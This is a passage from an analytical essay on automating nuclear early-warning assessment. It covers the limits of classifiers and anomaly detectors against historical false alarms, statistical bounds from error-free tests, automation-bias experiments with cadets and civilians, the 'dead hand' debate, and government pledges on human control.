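| Real mass attack with manoeuvring weapons | Attack: right | No match: wrong | Unfamiliar | Unpredictable |

None of the designs would catch the false raid of November 1979. The plan-matcher would accept it because its library describes test data of this kind, and the anomaly detector would not flag it for the same reason. Combining the programs' results by vote would not help, since they would all make the same error.

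The designs that correctly classify the September 1983 alarm as false would also classify a real attack with five missiles as false. This is unavoidable if they use only the display, because the two cases could produce the same display. An officer would need other information, such as the view from a second satellite, to tell them apart.

"Unfamiliar" appears in five of the six rows, for events that range from a broken part to a mass attack. Officers who treated it as a sign of error would dismiss the attack with manoeuvring weapons. If they treated it as a sign of danger, they would repeat the mistake of June 1980, when crews started engines because of a faulty chip. The sensible response is to look at the raw sensor data. An anomaly detector could be quite useful for deciding when to do that, but it would be very little use for predicting what officers will find.

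A much simpler program could do part of that work. For every missile on the display, it would search the direct sensor feeds for a matching detection and report how many it found. For the SLBMs displayed in November 1979 and June 1980, it would have reported zero matches within seconds, without a library or any training. It would have failed in September 1983, because the false signals came from the satellite itself, and it would have found a match for the Norwegian rocket in 1995, which was real.

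### No real attack to learn from

Designers who want to train a classifier have plenty of data on harmless events but only simulations of nuclear attacks. Recent wars provide a partial substitute, since Peck notes the heavy use of missiles and drones in the conflicts with Ukraine and Iran. Records of those launches can improve detection and may help a program learn something about how salvos unfold, but they contain no example of how a government would begin a nuclear war.

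The classifier therefore learns what the scenario writers expect. If they believe an attack must be massive, every attack in the training data will be massive, and the program will give five missiles a low score. Petrov's instructors taught him to expect the same thing, but he could at least ask whether a rogue crew might have launched a single missile.

A classifier can also learn artifacts of the simulator that have nothing to do with strategy. Simulated tracks may be smoother than real ones, with no missing readings or jammed links. If all the attacks in the training data are clean and many of the harmless events are messy, the program can treat clean data as a sign of attack. It would then give its highest scores to simulations, and a real attack that had already destroyed one or two radars would score lower than an exercise.

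Adding "simulation" as a third possible answer would not solve the problem, because the attack examples are simulations too. The designers would be giving two different labels to the same kind of data, and the program would have no real difference to separate them by.

A better remedy is to check where data came from before checking whether they are plausible. Each sensor could attach a cryptographic signature to its data, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The warning computer would reject any data without one. Labeling test data is a weaker protection, because the second tape used in November 1979 carried no test label. Signatures can also fail. On 6 March 1980, a wrongly set switch at a ground station in Australia sent out test data as real. Had the station signed its data after that switch, the false data would have carried a valid signature.

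### What a confidence score means

A classifier's probability can be a misleading answer to the officer's question. It may be badly wrong for data unlike anything in the training set, and it depends on the mix of attacks and harmless events that the designers chose.

A toy classifier could use only the number of missiles, *n*. It would compute the total −5 + 0.05*n* and convert it into a probability with the formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−total)).

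| Missiles displayed | Total | Reported probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −4.75 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 2,020 | 96 | Practically 100% |

Suppose no simulated attack in the training data had more than 1,500 missiles. The program has then learned nothing about a display of 2,020, but it still gives that display its highest score, because the score rises in a straight line with the number of missiles. A more complicated classifier may behave less simply, but nothing in its training forces it to be less confident about data unlike the examples it was trained on.

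Engineers can try to catch such cases with a separate check. One method flags any answer whose probability is close to 50 percent. In the toy example, it would flag a display of 100 missiles but not the display of 2,020. Another method measures the distance from the training data, as the anomaly detector does, and would flag the 2,020 missiles. Neither method would flag the raid of November 1979, which lay well inside the training data and received a probability far from 50 percent.

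The mixture of training examples causes trouble even when the data are familiar. Engineers call a program calibrated if its probabilities match what happens: among all the cases that it rates at 90 percent, nine in ten should turn out to be real. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a training set in which half the events are attacks. It rates a new display at 99 percent, which is odds of 99 to 1. An officer who thinks that the odds before the alarm were 1 to 1,000 has to correct for this:

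corrected odds = 99 × 1/1,000, or about 1 to 10

The probability of a real attack is then about 9 percent. In a crisis with starting odds of 1 to 10, the same display would give odds of about 10 to 1, a probability of 91 percent. So somebody has to supply the starting odds before the 99 percent on the screen can be converted into a probability of attack, and even professional forecasters differ enormously on those odds.

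Every alarm so far has been false, so designers can't use past alarms to check whether the program's scores are accurate. Any score above zero would look too high, even if the program was working well.

### How much an error-free test proves

The best public record for testing such a program is the count of routine missile display conferences from January 1979 to June 1980: 3,703, none of which involved an attack. Suppose the sensor data from all of them survived, and a program processed it without once reporting an attack.

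If the program's true error rate per event is *p* and the events are independent, the chance of no errors in *n* events is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably possible after the test. For small rates, this is very close to 3 ÷ *n*, which here is 3 ÷ 3,703, or 0.08 percent. With about 2,470 conferences a year, that rate would mean about two errors a year.

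The number of events matters little. Eighteen months without an error is consistent with up to 3 ÷ 1.5, or two, errors a year, however many events the sensors produced. A more sensitive satellite would supply more test cases, but the program would also have to judge more events each year. The program would need 300 years of clean records, or about 740,000 events at the old rate, to show with the same confidence that errors come less than once a century. An error-free run on a complete archive going back to the first satellites around 1970 would only lower the limit to one error in about 19 years.

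Two errors a year is an upper limit, and the program's true error rate might be far lower. At two errors a year, the chance of at least one during a 30-day crisis would be about 15 percent. The danger would depend on who may act on the program's output.

The calculation also favors the program because many of the 3,703 events were probably repeats, such as the same kind of reflection on successive days. If the events came in groups of ten, and a program got each group either all right or all wrong, the test would contain only 370 independent cases. The limit would then be two failed groups a year, or up to twenty errors.

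More seriously, the 3,703 events leave out false messages from computers and communications lines, the kind of fault that caused the American alarms. A program could pass the entire test without being tried on anything like the leaked simulation or the failed chip.

The test also does not show whether the program would recognise an attack. A program that always answered "no attack" would score perfectly. With no real attacks to test on, the upper limit on the rate of missed attacks is 100 percent. If the program detected all of 3,000 simulated attacks, the limit would fall to 0.1 percent, but only for attacks like the simulated ones.

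### Two programs that disagreed

Engineers often reduce the risk of a hidden error by having two teams write separate programs and comparing the results. The American warning system had something like this by accident. In 1985, Bowsher described how NORAD's computers used different hardware and software from those at the other three command posts.

A second program helps a great deal under ideal conditions. If each program wrongly accepts one harmless event in a thousand, and their errors are unrelated, both will accept the same event about once in 400 years at the rate of 1979 and 1980. They will give different results about five times a year, and each time someone will have to decide within minutes which result to trust, and someone will later have to find out why they differed.

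The second task is hard, and the Air Force had resolved only about half of the differences in five years. According to Bowsher, NORAD's 427M system didn't keep its functions separate, so changing its software was very difficult. The Defense Department had told Congress in 1982 that new computers would arrive by 1987, but by 1985 the date had slipped to 1992 at the earliest. Some differences may also have had no agreed right answer, because there had been no real attack to check the programs' assessments against.

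Two learned classifiers trained on the same scenarios would both accept a leaked copy of one of those scenarios. Their agreement would impress an officer but add almost no evidence, like the identical screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon in November 1979.

Slow replacement makes these problems worse, because the assumptions become outdated along with the machines. According to Hart and Goldwater, the system in use in 1980 was conceived in 1968 and came into service in 1979. An attack library from 1968 would have predated the Soviet multiple-warhead missiles that had made planners fear for the Minuteman silos.

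Frequent updates cause the opposite problem. A new version may give a different result for the same input, so the old version's clean record no longer fully applies. If engineers changed the program every year and counted only the current version's record, they could never rule out an error rate of three a year.

### What the United States is automating

Most of the publicly documented American work is on detection and tracking. It centres on FORGE (Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution), a ground system that processes data from infrared warning satellites. On 23 September 2025, the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado accepted FORGE's data-processing software for operations. Space Operations Command, which ran the Space Force's warning units, announced that the new software was "more automated" with the infrared sensors and would work faster and more accurately. The command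 said the software improved warning, but didn't mention using it to decide whether a set of launches is an attack.

Spending is moving in the same direction. Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, awarded the company SciTec $259 million in April 2025 for FORGE's ground processing. FORGE's allocation for fiscal 2027 is $97.7 million, according to ExecutiveBiz, a trade publication. Breaking Defense's *Space Force programs supporting Golden Dome see big FY27 budget boost* (2026) reports that the year's budget request also contains large increases for missile warning and tracking, partly to support the planned Golden Dome missile defence. GAO describes the planned warning satellites in low orbit as a complement to the next generation of larger infrared satellites. *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites* (Albon, 2026) reported on 1 October that the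 Space Force had retired the last two satellites of the Defense Support Program, the type that should have detected the missiles in the 1979 and 1980 alarms had they been real.

FORGE comes closer to assessment when it combines data from different sensors. Sodders reports that it will take in data from ground radars, and quotes a Space Force colonel who expects to match a satellite detection with a radar track. This would automate corroboration, the evidence that supported the right conclusion in all four alarms. By early 2027 FORGE should also support the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, which runs the round-the-clock warning mission.

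The same colonel complained that older data were often "stovepiped", meaning held in separate systems, and said that FORGE would process everything centrally. That should make it easier to compare sensors. But the feeds that exposed the false raid of November 1979 were useful because they bypassed NORAD's computers. If a satellite detection and a radar track both go through one processor, a fault there could create a false match between them. Sodders doesn't mention a way for officers to check FORGE using data that bypasses it, and keeping one would be an inexpensive safeguard.

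The clearest American move towards automated assessment is the request that Peck describes. In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, asked companies for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". It wants software that combines radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports to detect, characterise and attribute events. The software should deliver results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. It should also produce "confidence-scored alerts" for people to review or for automated systems to use directly.

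This was a request for proposals, so it shows what the Pentagon wants but not what it already has. Peck presents the project mainly as a tool for missile defence, where operators must quickly choose which targets to use scarce interceptors on, and a few seconds can matter. A few seconds matter much less when officers are judging an apparent ICBM attack, because they may wait ten minutes or more for radar data.

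If the score included intelligence reports, those reports would raise the score of any alarm during a crisis. An officer who saw 90 percent on the screen and then allowed for the crisis separately would be counting the same evidence twice. The software could avoid this by showing one score from the sensors alone and another that includes intelligence.

GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, also sees a role for AI in analysis. He thinks AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would notice them, giving leaders more warning. He said that AI would not replace humans for key decisions, and that the country was "not where we need to be yet" in using new technology.

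### What Russia and China are automating

Russia has said less, and the state of its satellites is uncertain. The *Early warning* page of Podvig's website, Russian strategic nuclear forces, lists four satellites that may have been operational in January 2026, which would be enough for continuous coverage. But headlines in the site's *Blog archive* describe the satellite system as "not in good shape" on 28 December 2025 and, four days later, as perhaps "not dead yet". If the satellites are unreliable, Russian officers depend more on radar, and therefore on how well software can interpret a radar track.

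In an interview reported by TASS, the head of RTI Group, a Russian company, described plans to modernise the warning radars with machine learning and large-scale data analysis. He said this would help to determine much faster what kind of object a radar had detected and where it was heading. This is the detection step, which probably went wrong in 1995. A learned model could do better if its training data included large research rockets, but otherwise it might make the same mistake more quickly.

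Russia's most definite recent announcement about AI concerns air defence rather than nuclear warning. In June 2026 the defence minister, Andrei Belousov, said the country was developing AI-based air defence systems as a priority for that year, according to MercoPress' *Russia says it is developing AI-based air defense systems* (2026). Related measures included mobile groups with interceptor drones. Drone attacks on Russia give such systems a steady supply of real examples to learn from, which nuclear warning systems lack.

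China is linking its sensors as it moves towards launching on warning. Engineers at the Nanjing Research Institute of Electronics Technology have built a prototype that combines data from radar, satellites, optical sensors and electronic reconnaissance, and they say the Chinese military has deployed it. The Star's *China deploys prototype of missile defence system with planet-wide coverage* (2025) quotes them as saying that it can schedule up to 1,000 data-processing tasks in parallel. That figure measures computing capacity and doesn't show that the system can follow 1,000 missiles or judge whether they form an attack.

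Speed matters for launch on warning, the policy China seems to be adopting. Erickson (2025), summarising the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military, writes that large ground radars can probably add to the satellites' warning and send information to commanders, potentially in time for a counterstrike before the first explosion. Gebara (2026), in testimony to Congress, also described a Chinese shift towards this policy. A country that plans to fire before any warhead lands must assess an attack from sensor data alone, so a false raid in the shared data would be more dangerous there than in a country that waits for explosions.

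## Who should have the last word, the officer or the machine?

Harold Brown trusted people to catch the warning system's mistakes. In 1980 he assured President Carter that "human safeguards" left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken", according to the National Security Archive. He meant the officers who read the data. In his memorandum on the November 1979 alarm, he had praised a design that "places human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes".

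Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about autonomous weapons, made the best-known modern version of the argument in his book *Army of None* (2018). He argued that a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was programmed to do, without understanding the consequences. Chatham House adds that programmers could include the number of incoming missiles in a warning algorithm but could not foresee every situation, and that a system trained in one environment may fail in another.

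People can notice things that nobody wrote a rule about. Petrov became suspicious partly because the computer's reliability rating was so high, and a program would flag its own top rating as suspicious only if somebody had programmed it to. This is a good reason to keep a person involved, but it doesn't show how often that person will be right.

### When people got it wrong

Twenty-five days before Petrov's alarm, in a case where people made the judgement at every stage, Soviet officers misjudged a different warning and killed 269 people. According to Chatham House, ground controllers were tracking an American surveillance plane near Kamchatka when a Korean airliner, off course because of an autopilot error, crossed its path on the radar. They mistook the airliner for the spy plane. The fighter pilot who followed it could see the aircraft and reported flashing lights, but this did not change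 the controllers' minds, and he fired when they ordered him to.

In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the opposite problem in two accidents in 2003, when failures in the tracking and identification systems of Patriot air defence missiles contributed to three deaths. The crews' established practice was to leave the system on its automated settings.

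The nuclear alarms give mixed support to Brown's confidence. In November 1979 NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was false. Officers elsewhere were quicker to doubt it, but they had direct sensor feeds to check, and nothing suggests their judgement was better.

Petrov's case depends much more on the person. Chatham House says he was on shift only because a colleague was ill, whereas Hoffman says he worked a regular shift twice a month. Either way, somebody else would have been in charge on most nights. Petrov had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, and Bruce Blair, who met him, thought he "had not been trained and conditioned to respond to warnings by checking boxes". If Blair was right, the episode is a poor argument for relying on duty officers in general, because most of them have that training. Chatham House suggests including people with different backgrounds,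 such as scientists, but concedes that more perspectives could slow decisions down.

### Experiments on taking a machine's advice

Automation bias can take two forms. A person may act on a machine's bad advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the machine raised no alert (an error of omission). People can also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

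Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, used such advice in a security task. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with parts of each hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had been through "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was correct.

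People who knew a little about AI relied on it most. Those in the middle of the range had an estimated 25 percent chance of changing an answer after AI advice, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who got every round right.

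These figures measure how much people relied on advice, not how often it misled them, because a switch to a correct answer counts the same as a switch to a wrong one. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, hardly better than tossing a coin, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser.

The 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues is more useful here because they tested future officers and counted mistakes. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted mistakes only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

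| | Civilians | West Point cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

About half of the advice in the experiment was correct, so the last row is the better guide to how a person behaves when the machine is wrong. The groups still differed after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. Training may explain the difference, but the study can't prove that, and the civilians had taken the survey three years earlier.

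The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, but that number is probably misleading. It too is a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, so taken literally it would mean that cadets rejected correct advice almost nine times out of ten. Most of them had probably already chosen the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot distinguish distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

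Even 8.3 percent would be a worrying error rate for a single officer judging a nuclear warning, but we can't infer the rate for that job from this experiment. The cadets could work out the answer by looking at the aircraft, whereas an officer may have only the machine's output. The AI adviser was also wrong half the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Until its first error, a warning program that had correctly dismissed thousands of harmless events would be a consistently accurate system.

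One result does carry over fairly directly. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told the adviser had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing. They took its reported reliability into account, as good officers should. Nobody could honestly describe a program that assesses nuclear attacks as extensively tested, because there are no real attacks to test it on.

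The experiment did not cover errors of omission, in which people overlook a problem because an automated system failed to flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this has happened in aviation and in monitoring work. It also describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Labelling data is very different from judging an attack, but effort matters in a command post too, especially when officers have only a few minutes.

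### The case for a faster machine

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear strategy, argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the president might soon have too little time to respond to an attack. Hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would shorten the warning, but detecting the attack, deciding what to do and sending the order would take as long as before. Lowther and McGiffin proposed considering an artificial intelligence system that could detect an attack and direct the nuclear forces itself, using responses decided in advance.

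Few people in government welcomed this. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre and otherwise wanted to spread the technology, said nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause. Luke O'Brien, writing on the same website as Lowther and McGiffin, replied that the idea of a dead hand should not be revived.

Lowther and McGiffin were right that time can run out, as the Pentagon's 1981 report had found for submarine attacks. But their proposal combines checking a warning with carrying out the response, and the two could be kept separate. Software that compares a display with the sensor feeds in seconds gives the president more time to think, but having it also carry out the response removes the minutes in which people discovered the errors in 1979 and 1980.

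The best argument for an automatic response is deterrence, since an enemy has little reason to kill the leadership if retaliation will follow anyway. That benefit depends on the enemy knowing about the system and believing it works. The risk of a mistaken launch exists every day, even when nobody is thinking of attacking. Reliable ways to pass authority to a surviving leader would address much of the same problem, and submarines at sea could still carry out that leader's order.

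The Soviet Union built a system like this, called Perimeter, but kept a few people involved in the launch. According to the National Security Archive's summary of accounts by David Hoffman and others, Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would destroy the political leadership and the central command. Under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leaders, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos. Blair was uneasy that Perimeter left launch orders to so few people "with so much automation".

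This description comes from researchers and interviews, not from published Soviet operating orders. The exact conditions and the degree of automation remain uncertain, as does how the system has changed over the years, which the Archive says only Russian declassification can clarify.

If the reports are accurate, Perimeter was less exposed to false alarms than its reputation suggests. Sunlight on clouds could make five missiles appear on a screen, but it could not set off the instruments that detect nuclear explosions or cut the leaders' communications. A government that trusted such a system could also wait when a warning came, because retaliation no longer depended on the leaders surviving. Perimeter's danger lay in other failures, such as an accidental explosion while communications were down, with very few people left to question the order to retaliate.

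### Raw data and time

War may have been avoided in these false alarms because officers had good evidence and a few minutes to check it, rather than because of heroism or clever software. Brown gave most of the credit for November 1979 to people's good judgement, but his own account supports this explanation at least as well. The Russians probably had the evidence and the time in 1995 too. If Podvig is right about Soviet practice, others would have had time to correct a mistake by Petrov in 1983.

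Procedures helped less than raw data and time did. In June 1980 they kept forces on alert long after officers had recognised the error. The Soviet command centres that ignored a false alert order in the mid-1970s were right to depart from procedure. Procedures helped most when they required somebody to check the sensors before acting, as SAC's new rule did after June 1980.

The explanation fits Petrov's decision least well. He had poor raw data and reported a false alarm within minutes, without waiting for the radars. Even good evidence requires judgement, because somebody has to look at the data and be willing to believe them over the display. But good evidence makes the task much easier, and an ordinary officer could have done what SAC's staff did in 1979.

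An officer with three minutes to judge a warning may do no better than a machine, and the time available depends largely on policy. According to the National Security Archive, Blair thinks the launch-under-attack option weakened earlier safeguards, such as confirming that an attack was in progress or had already occurred. Critics of the Minuteman force argue for taking the missiles off high alert because a false warning is more dangerous when missiles are ready to launch almost instantly.

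### A program that may only raise doubts

A compromise would let software report evidence against a warning but never confirm one. The program could report that no sensor had detected the displayed missiles, or that they had supposedly landed too soon to be real. It could therefore only discourage a launch, which is the safer direction because a mistaken launch is usually much worse than a delay.

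The difficulty is that officers can learn something from the program's silence. Suppose it raises a doubt about 95 percent of false alarms and 2 percent of real attacks. The two likelihood ratios are then:

- after a doubt: 0.02 ÷ 0.95, or about 1/48
- after silence: 0.98 ÷ 0.05, or about 20

In a crisis where the starting odds of a real attack are 1 to 10, a doubt from the program lowers them to about 1 to 475, while silence raises them to about 2 to 1, a probability of 66 percent. In the earlier example of a mass attack, launching began to look like the better choice at roughly those odds. The program's silence therefore in effect confirms the warning, although its designers had ruled out confirmations.

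Changing the wording on the screen cannot remove this effect. If a program raises doubts more often about false alarms than about real attacks, then when it raises none, that is evidence that the attack is real. The better the program is at spotting false alarms, the stronger this evidence is. Seeing no doubts would tell the officer nothing only if the program raised them equally often in both cases, which would make it useless as a check.

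An officer could also give the program's silence far too much weight. The 95 percent figure is an average over many kinds of false alarm. If the program judged only size and pattern, it might raise a doubt about just 5 percent of leaked exercise scenarios, which are written to look real. For a leak like the one in November 1979, the ratio after silence would be 0.98 ÷ 0.95, or almost exactly one. Silence would then be almost no evidence in the case where the display was most frightening, but an officer who knew only the average would treat it as strong evidence.

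The program can also mislead officers when it questions an attack. The assumption that it wrongly questions only 2 percent of real attacks might hold for massive strikes but be far off for small ones. If its designers expected every attack to be massive, it might question 90 percent of real five-missile attacks, and its doubt would be almost no evidence about whether five missiles were real. Officers would still be inclined to accept that doubt, since people tend to stop checking a system with a perfect record, and the program would have one if it had questioned every alarm so far, because all of them were false.

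It would be risky to let the program delay a response by itself. Wrongly doubting a small attack may do little harm, but not if the attack is aimed at the leadership or command links. A compulsory ten-minute hold might be harmless during an ICBM attack but disastrous if submarines had fired from close to the coast. An enemy who knew about the hold would try to trigger it, perhaps by putting stray data into the system, a possibility that worried Hart and Goldwater in 1980. A broken program could also impose the hold by mistake.

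It would be safer if a doubt raised by the program required people to make checks before anyone recommended a launch, such as opening the sensor feeds, telephoning another command post and recording what they found. The program would have no control over the forces, and an officer with direct evidence of an attack could proceed. A doubt should also lapse when new data arrive, because a reason to question a report of five missiles may not apply to a report of two hundred more.

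### What the officer should see

If the program displays only the word "doubtful" or a confidence score, the officer has to take its judgment on trust. The officer needs to know which of the four questions raised the doubt, what data the program used, and what it could not check. The table shows a hypothetical display of this kind for two of the historical alarms.

| Question | November 1979 | September 1983 |
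|---|---|---|
| Size | About 1,400 missiles: enough for a massive attack, and typical of exercise data | Five missiles: too few for a massive attack, possible for a limited one |
| Pattern | Fits a planned first strike, and fits exercise scenarios | Launches one after another, apparently from one base: unlike a massive attack |
| Corroboration | Over 200 SLBMs displayed, none in the satellite or radar feeds, all sensors working | One satellite only; nothing visible by telescope; radars unable to detect a missile before about 12:35 a.m. |
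| Political context | Left to the officer | Left to the officer |

The 1979 column would have pointed an officer straight to the decisive evidence. In 1983 the display could not have settled the matter, but it would have shown that it was too early to be reassured because the radars had detected nothing. It would also have shown when to expect better evidence. An American missile launched at 12:15 would have come within range of the Soviet radars about 20 to 28 minutes later, so the officer could have told the General Staff how long it would need to wait.

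The program should keep the rows separate. If it added them up, 1,400 missiles in a convincing pattern might outweigh the empty sensor feeds, and the officer would see only a high score. The program should also leave out political context, so that officers don't count it twice.

Officers need easy access to the raw data, because extra effort can discourage people from correcting a machine, as the labelling experiment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests. The raw feeds should appear beside the program's findings and reach the screen without passing through the same computer. The screen should also make "not checked" look very different from "checked, no objection", because an officer could easily mistake a blank space left by a failed radar link for "no objection".

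### What governments have promised

Governments have mostly promised to keep people in charge of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they have said much less about the assessment that comes before it.

| Commitment | What people must control | Does it cover attack assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | All actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Yes, by implication |
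| China and the United States, November 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| US defence authorisation act, December 2024 | Carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use | No |
| UN General Assembly, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Probably, but it doesn't mention early warning |

The 2022 wording is the most useful, because an assessment plainly informs the president's decision. But the wording doesn't specify how much a person must do. An officer who glances at a score of 99 percent and passes it on is involved, and might even count as in control.

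Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the narrower promise when they met on 16 November 2024, agreeing that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep that promise while software alone judged whether an attack was under way and how large it was, provided that a person gave the final order. The president would then have the last word, but would base the decision on the software's assessment.

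American law has a similar gap. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 states as policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the requirement for positive human action to carry out the president's decision. A stricter bill from 2023, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, would have barred federal money for launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control. It did not become law in that Congress, and it too covered launching and targeting weapons, so the Pentagon could still have automated a warning assessment.

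The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is broader, demanding human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they will ensure this. It also warns of two assessment problems: AI could distort the information available to decision makers and shorten the time they have. The resolution does not bind governments, however, and it sets no standard for what an officer must be able to see or check.

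The United Nations vote on the resolution was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France all voted against it, and *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear weapons state either opposed it or abstained. Britain and France voted against a text that quotes their own 2022 promise. The resolution attributes that promise only to them, and cites the United States for the narrower statement with China.

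A companion resolution on military AI in general did much better, passing by 167 votes to 5, although the United States and Russia also opposed it. The American delegation objected that it could lead to "a global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026, the first UN gathering on the subject (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*).

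The nuclear resolution also put the subject on the General Assembly's provisional agenda for its 2026 session. At a UN conference on 4 December 2026, the 75 countries that have committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to keep those weapons under human control and warned about building AI into command systems. *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference.
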